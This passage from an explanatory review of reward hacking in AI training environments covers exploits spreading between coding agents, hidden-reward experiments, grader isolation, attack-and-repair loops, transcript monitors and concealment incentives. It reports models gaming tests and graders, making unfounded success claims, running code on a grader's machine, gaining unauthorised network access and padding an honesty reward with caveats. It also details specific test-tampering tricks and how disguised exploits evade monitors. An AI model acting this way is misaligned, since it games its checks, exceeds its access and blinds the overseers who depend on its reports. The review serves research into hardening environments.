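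A second set of documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, did have the expected effect. After the same training, the model more often judged actions by their consequences when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one. They tested one model in one environment, and larger collections of documents might work better.

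### Exploits that pass from agent to agent

Coding agents increasingly work in teams, in which one agent may plan a program, another write it and a third review it. Hu and colleagues tested whether an exploit could spread through such a team. Their sources were two of the models they had trained, one of which had learned mainly to alter how the test software reports results, and the other mainly to end the tests early. They then showed fourteen models without this training up to ten of a source's passing solutions to other problems before each model wrote its own solution.

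The researchers counted an exploit only if they could identify it in the code and the program passed the faulty grader but failed a stricter one. These are the rates after a model had seen ten solutions.

| Model | Altering the reports | Ending the tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
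| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The exploits came from small models with 12 and 14 billion parameters, and some of the models that copied them were far more capable. Most of the smaller models copied almost nothing. An agent must be able and willing to use an exploit, so a low copying rate can reflect either weakness or good conduct. Hu and colleagues think the altered reports spread more easily than commands to stop early because their code looks like ordinary, reusable test code, while a command to stop early has no obvious connection with the task.

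An agent that rarely used exploits on its first attempt could use them more often after failing. When a program failed, the researchers showed the agent the error messages and let it try again. GPT-5.5, which had copied almost nothing at first, then used an exploit in 24.9% of the tasks where its first attempt had failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 19.2%.

The exploit could also spread to agents that never saw the source's work. Hu and colleagues set up chains in which only the first agent saw that work, and each later agent learned from the solutions of the one before. On the full set of problems, honest solutions usually displaced the exploits. On hard problems, however, exploits persisted in several chains, and among copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro the early ending became more common from one agent to the next. Code comments justifying it also became more frequent and more persuasive.

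A short calculation shows when an exploit will grow. Let x be the small share of passing solutions that contain it, and suppose each agent sees k of them. The chance that one of those k contains the exploit is about kx. If an agent that sees one such example copies it with probability θ, about kθx of all attempts will contain the exploit. If honest attempts succeed with probability u, the exploit's new share of passing solutions is about

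x′ = (kθ / u) x

The exploit spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.06, kθ/u is 1.5 on hard problems where u = 0.2, so a share of 2% grows to 3% and then 4.5%. On easier problems where u = 0.6, it is 0.5, so the same share shrinks to 1% and then 0.5%. Whether the exploit spreads can therefore depend on how difficult the problems are, even if agents are equally willing to copy.

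Exploits also spread between agents through plans written in plain language. The researchers had the source agent, which altered reports, write plans for other agents to carry out. When the source agent could revise a plan after seeing the results, Llama 3.3 used an exploit on 40.9% of problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 13.5%. With an untrained planner, no model exceeded about 1%. Some agents that assigned work to others never used the exploit themselves, but they preferred the exploiting agent to an honest version of the same model because its record of passed tests looked better.

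Players spread exploits too. Within hours of Bungie's repair of a loot cave in *Destiny*, a video showed a new one. Viewers of such a video know that it shows an exploit and can decide whether to use it, and designers can see the video and fix the fault. The agents, however, received exploits as examples of working code, sometimes with comments justifying them. Designers won't learn of exploits passed between agents this way unless someone inspects the code.

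Language models can also pick up exploits by reading about them, much as players do on forums. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards but contained no demonstrations. In these preliminary experiments, such documents could make a model hack more or less often. Published accounts of reward hacking may therefore influence models later trained on them.

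## Remedies tried in training environments

Most of the game designers' remedies have a counterpart in reinforcement learning. Trainers can stop rewarding an exploit, move the grader out of the agent's reach, let testers attack the environment, retest it after each change, read records of what agents did, and tell agents the rules. Researchers have usually judged these remedies by how often a deliberate attack still succeeds, and have seldom measured what a model learns in the repaired environment.

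### Changing what earns reward

A trainer who knows which behaviour wrongly earns reward can stop rewarding it or, if it forms a loop, cancel the gain with potential-based shaping. But an exploit that nobody has noticed keeps earning reward while the trainer adjusts other things. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately reproduced this situation. The company sells such training and published the results alongside an offer of free runs, so it had a commercial reason to present the experiments as cheap and useful.

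The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, on writing tasks with a visible and a hidden reward. One task asked for a short text about the benefits of exercise that met nine conditions, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. The visible reward depended on how well the text met them. The hidden reward was for using the word "silver", which the instructions never mentioned. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the total was

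reward = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden

Silver has nothing to do with exercise, so the researchers could count every exploit without judging what qualified as one. One run of 100 training steps took half an hour and cost $0.64.

To test whether a rare exploit is safe, researchers asked for a story about an ancient forest, with no other conditions, and rewarded a different hidden word in each run.

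| Hidden word | Stories using it before training | Training steps until half used it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

After 100 steps, 47.7% of the stories contained "Tuesday" and the share was still rising. Prime Intellect concluded that no exploit is too rare for a model to find during training, though a rare one takes longer. The starting rates are rough, since they match counts of one story in 640 for "Tuesday" and two in 640 for "copper". At one in 640, a batch of 128 stories has only an 18% chance of containing the word, which helps explain the slow start. An exploit that a model tries once in a million attempts would have about a 1% chance of appearing in the 12,800 attempts of such a run, so rarity gives some protection, but less as training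 gets longer.

The researchers then kept the hidden reward for "silver" and changed how the visible reward worked.

| What earned the visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the texts used "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| meeting every condition | stayed near 0 | 38 |
| meeting the easiest condition | full from the start | 47 |
| meeting any one condition | full from the start | 51 |
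| average over all conditions | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| average over seven conditions | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

If every text fails the visible task, or every text succeeds, the only difference the training algorithm can learn from is whether a text contains "silver". If the model can still improve at the visible task, the two rewards compete. Prime Intellect therefore treats hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly written rewards. A model can learn to exploit the same flaw quickly or slowly, depending on what else it has to learn. This fits Thaman's finding that models used more exploits on harder tasks. However, the company gives one figure for each setting and no results from repeated runs, so a difference as small as 47 versus 51 steps may be due to chance. Moderate difficulty also delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it.

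One attempt to block the exploit backfired. The researchers added a condition that no word could contain the letter v, which rules out "silver". But it also rules out many ordinary words, which made the intended task harder. The visible reward levelled off early, and the model turned to the hidden reward, which "silver" still earned.

Rebalancing rewards has reduced hacking in simpler settings. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied agents in Atari games, simulated robots and small grid worlds. Rebalancing reduced the frequency of hacking by 32.4% and lowered performance by 3.2%. A combination of remedies reduced hacking by 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%, and the researchers expect worse trade-offs outside controlled tests. In 600 further runs, hacking depended most on how closely the reward matched the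 real goal. More complicated reward functions led to slightly more hacking, probably because there were more ways to exploit them.

### Moving the grader out of reach

An agent that works on the same computer as its grader can delete a failing test or replace a program that the grader relies on. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moved grading into a separate, isolated environment and copied only the agent's output files into it. They then used a model to repair the remaining weaknesses. To test the result, they told stronger models to pass 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench without doing the work. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful attacker.

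| What Claude Opus 5 attempted | Original grader | Separate grader | Separate grader after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Doing the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separating the grader from the agent blocked most published exploits without hurting honest attempts, but it did little to stop an attacker who had read the grader's code. Such an attacker can submit files that satisfy the grader's checks without tampering with the grader. In an earlier audit, an agent that had to add a setting to a configuration file put it in a comment. The system ignores comments, but the text still satisfied the grader's check. Trainers therefore need to keep the grader's code secret as well as protect it from changes.

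They can also grade what a solution does over time. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent an hour to repair a fault in running business software, such as a workplace chat service, in each of 20 tasks. One hidden set of checks tests whether the service handles new traffic properly for three minutes after the agent finishes. The other restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed. In 782 failed attempts, the change was in place when the agent declared the job done but did not survive a restart or a recurrence of the fault.

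Fu and colleagues also tested whether a false report could fool the grader. They altered one task so that an outside program brought the fault back about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 attempts, and the grader failed all 11. In each of those attempts, the agent had run a test that happened to work before the fault returned, so the reports show overconfidence rather than deliberate deception.

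An earlier version of the tasks had a worse problem. Its instructions left out what the agent had to submit, and the agent could send data to the machine that ran the grader. Claude Opus 5 hid a program in that data, and the grader's machine automatically unpacked it and ran the program. Fu and colleagues blamed how they had built the environment and revised the tasks. Hiding a grader's code is not enough if the grader will still run code that an agent sends it.

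### Models that attack and models that repair

Before trainers use an environment, they can have models attack it, as game studios do with learning agents. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the graders. The models succeeded on 323, or 16%. Zeng and colleagues later reported 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%, from what appear to be the same attempts, so the figure depends partly on how researchers count overlapping tasks.

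Many tasks had more than one weakness. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Agents passed by installing empty software packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display program, or by replacing the command that lists screen sizes with a script that printed the expected answer. Blocking one of these tricks would not have stopped the others.

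Zhong and colleagues therefore repeated the attack after each repair. One model, the hacker, tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer edits the grader to reject that exploit. A solver then does the task honestly to check that the new grader still accepts good work, and the hacker attacks again. The hacker can read the grader's code, which helps a weaker model prepare an environment for a stronger one. In one task, the reward was the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program. A hacker that had read the code slowed down the reference program and earned credit for a speed-up of more than 93,000-fold. Without the code, the hacker did not find this trick in any of 49 attempts.

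In Zeng and colleagues' version on Terminal Bench, the cheap model GPT-5.6 Luna did both the attacking and the repairing. The success rate of Opus 5's attacks after it had read the code fell from 96.1% to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. When the hacker could not read the code, the final success rate was 91.2%. A single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected in advance left the rate at 83.3%.

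One task shows why repeated repairs helped. The agent had to correct a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers, and could replace the grader's tests with its own. After the fixer stopped this, the hacker disabled the function that the grader used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker overwrote that too. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers, skipped tests or ended the program early, and the fixer made another repair each time. Opus 5 failed to cheat the final grader in three attempts, but it succeeded all three times against a grader that had received one large repair.

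Whether an audit finds exploits also depends on the attacking model. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack 49 coding tasks and found exploits in 22.4% of them. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8%. Both models were shown part of the correct solution, which an agent in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 32.0% of the tasks, and 31% of its passing "exploits" were actually the correct solution. An audit therefore has to compare each suspected exploit with a known correct solution, because a model told to cheat sometimes solves the task correctly.

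Some grader weaknesses show up without an attacker. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran the graders on the 780 results. Five graders accepted clearly wrong answers, and none of the model attacks had exposed these five. One of them accepted a table in which the key values were no longer numbers, because it checked only each table's number of rows and minimum value.

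Human repairs leave gaps too. For SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of coding tasks, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 look for exploits in 100 of the remaining tasks, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and it found exploits in 23. One passing program was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

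### Repairs that reject good solutions

A repair can introduce new faults, as the late change to Nadu did. In Rajan's experiment, a model wrote new tests to block known exploits, but 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) rejected the correct solution. Some of these faulty tests loaded code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of what the program was supposed to do.

Another model also could not reliably identify which tests worked. It rated 92 tests as effective, and Rajan could check 61 of these ratings by running the tests. Only 31 of the 61 tests accepted the correct solution and rejected the exploit. In one run, the model classified seven of eight flawed tasks as repaired, but only one was. The sample is small. Trainers can do a simple check by running every new test on a correct solution and on the exploit it is meant to stop.

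A single correct solution may not be enough for this check. Zhong and colleagues had the loop repair the grader for KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast programs for graphics chips, and checked each repair against one reference program. Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped working, but the final grader also rejected every honest solution from both models. The fixers had blocked a standard way of loading a program. Most honest solutions needed it, but the reference program did not use it, so the check missed the problem.

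One fixer had noticed the problem and narrowed the block. But the fixers shared their repairs across tasks, and the next updates restored the broad version, much as CCP's points exploit returned with a later expansion. The researchers finally had a model relax two of the defences. The grader then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's, and still stopped every attack. A loosened grader needs to be tested against attacks again, though. When the researchers made the same change to an earlier version, the success rate of Gemini's unaided attacks rose from 0% to 61%.

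On Terminal Bench, a solver model tried every repaired grader, but Zhong and colleagues still saw honest success fall from 76.1% to 65.2%. One new test compared each step of a calculation with a reference, so it rejected solutions that used a different but legitimate method. Zeng and colleagues lost much less honest success by adding checks. They had a model review each repair, replayed all the good solutions they had collected, and had a new solver try the task without help. Opus 5's honest success rate was 91.2% with these checks and 71.2% without them. Dropping the checks lowered the success rate of attacks that used the grader's code only from 63.1% to 57.5%.

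The solver caught a fault that all 11 stored solutions had missed. One repair no longer copied across a file that a new solution needed. Fu and colleagues use a routine check that takes less work. In every experiment, they run a prepared repair, which must pass, and an agent that does nothing, which must fail.

A grader that rejects good solutions may also encourage exploits. In Prime Intellect's runs, the hidden reward came to dominate soonest when the model could rarely earn the visible one. An overly strict grader could have the same effect if it left even one exploit open.

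### Reading the record

Trainers usually have to find exploits by reading records of what agents did. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* draws on Auriel W's years of reading such records, including work on Google's Gemini models, and shows how agents learn bad habits from ordinary software faults. In one example, a simulated sales database sometimes returns old data. An agent using it makes sensible decisions, loses reward because the data was wrong, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, a customer-support agent earns reward when a ticket changes to "resolved", so it closes tickets without solving the problem.

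She also lists environments that:

- return a default value when a request times out, so the agent never learns to try again
- carry over data from one attempt to the next
- round rewards until good and mediocre work score the same
- use only tidy data, or offer buttons that the real product doesn't have.

She thinks trainers should repair an environment that causes failures more than 5% of the time before they blame the model. To apply this threshold, someone has to read failed attempts and decide whether the model or the environment was at fault. The 5% is a rule of thumb from experience, and she gives no measurements to support it. Its meaning also depends on whether the trainer counts attempts or requests. If 5% of attempts hit a fault, 95% remain usable, but if each request has a 5% chance of failing, only about 36% of attempts with 20 requests will be free of faults. She advises trainers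 to make environments stop with an error when something breaks, because losing an attempt does less harm than learning from a bad one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, staff noticed Claude Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those environments for exploits and other faults, and required each repaired one to pass a new review. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use.

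Models can read far more transcripts than people can, but their judgments of what counts as suspicious differ. Fu and colleagues asked four models to give each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant suspicious behaviour, such as looking for solution files, and 0.85 or more meant a strategy for passing the checks without a proper repair. All four models scored 2,272 transcripts.

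| Judge | Flagged at any level | Flagged as an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The judges agreed more closely when ranking the transcripts by suspiciousness. The rank correlation between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Such scores can help people choose which transcripts to read first, but a threshold set for one judge would not work for another. Opus 5.5 refused to score 696 of the 3,000 transcripts.

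For simpler agents, Shihab and colleagues built six automatic detectors for signs of hacking, such as a reward that rises while performance on the real goal falls. On 2,156 attempts labelled by experts, the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. But 21.3% of those attempts involved hacking, and if only 1% had, the same error rates would have made about seven in eight alarms false. The method also needs a measure of the real goal, and a trainer with a good, practical one could use it as the reward.

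Prime Intellect found that changes in the rest of a model's writing may warn of an exploit. When the hidden reward was for "Tuesday", the model began to write a different kind of story, and the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. The reward for "copper" had almost no side effects, because copper objects fit easily into a forest tale. The company also found that the hidden reward varied most between attempts just as the exploit began to spread rapidly. This second sign comes too late to be much use, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that earn it, so it always peaks when half of the attempts already use the exploit.

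### Telling the agent the rules

Instructions can reduce exploits, as they did in Roth and colleagues' text games, but they are unreliable. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes mention a rule against cheating in their reasoning and break it anyway.

In Prime Intellect's experiments, telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours made the exploit take off sooner, after 41 steps compared with 64 without an instruction. With permission to optimise for any scoring pattern, it took off after 51 steps. In a model with three billion parameters, the exploit took off after 53 steps with the ban and 66 without an instruction, but did not take off within 100 steps with permission. The researchers suspect that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely to come up, and that small models handle the word "not" poorly. The instruction banned a topic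 without mentioning rewards or cheating, and larger models may handle negation better, so the result may not support Prime Intellect's warning about telling models not to hack.

False statements about the environment can also cause problems. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. It now asks outside testers to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet", which remains a clear rule even if the barrier fails. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that a task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for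 another way to complete it.

Trainers can also permit the exploit during training, which in some experiments limited wider misbehaviour but did not teach the model the task.

### Penalties that teach concealment

Penalising detected exploits can lead training to favour exploits that escape detection. In an invented example, an exploit earns 1 point if it goes unnoticed and loses 1 point if a monitor catches it. Honest work earns 1 point when it succeeds, but it succeeds only one time in five, so it averages 0.2. If the monitor catches 80% of open exploits but only 10% of disguised ones, an open exploit averages −0.6 points and a disguised one 0.8, so training would favour disguise. The penalty would have to exceed 7 points before honest work averaged more than a disguised exploit. A monitor that works well on open cheating can therefore give a trainer false confidence.

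For this reason Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, since the model could learn to hide its real thinking. It found that configuration mistakes had caused some training runs to reward or penalise reasoning anyway, and changed its software to make this less likely. When it added a monitor for attempts to break out of training environments, it adjusted the monitor so that models would have no incentive to evade it. Anthropic has not published figures on how well these precautions work. Rajan cites two studies in which models learned to evade monitors during training.

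Rewarding openness has a similar weakness. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model collected it by adding disclaimers and caveats.

### Whether better environments train better models

Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of their repairs on training to future work. Rajan makes no claim about it either, but cites mixed results. In one experiment on short programming problems, training with leaky tests changed later performance by only 0.20 percentage points. But Arctic-SWE's developers strengthened the tests in three collections of coding tasks and reported better results from training.

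Weak tests let bad examples into training data. Rajan examined 873 recorded attempts that had passed their tests, taken from the material used to train an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the correct solution in a case that the task described. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of all the attempts to be wrong, and the rest of the differences to be harmless or unclear. One wrong program recognised the random numbers used in the tests and looked up the expected answers in a table. Across a larger part of the same collection, Rajan confirmed 324 wrong solutions and, for 290 of them, produced a test that rejects the wrong answer and accepts the right one. Models made all of these judgements, and no person labelled the cases.

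Anthropic's experiment with 80 exploitable environments is the most direct evidence that such environments do harm. The company suspects that its clean-up prevented worse incidents, but it did not train a second model on the old mix of environments for comparison. In a later account of the incidents, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

Several practices have not yet been properly tested. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI plans to measure how much it helps to remove easy exploits when difficult ones remain. Trainers need to know this because no attack-and-repair method has removed every exploit from a varied set of tasks. EleutherAI also wants to test "canaries", easily hacked problems that would show when a model starts to exploit its training. Roth and colleagues likewise suggest planting known loopholes in training environments, but have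 so far used them only to test finished models.

CCP's practice of paying players for reports has only a loose counterpart in reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect offered more than $5,000 in computing credits as prizes for the most innovative experiments on reward hacking, and asked entrants to publish the environments they built. The prizes encourage people to study exploits in small models, but do not reward them for reporting flaws in the environments that companies use to train large ones.
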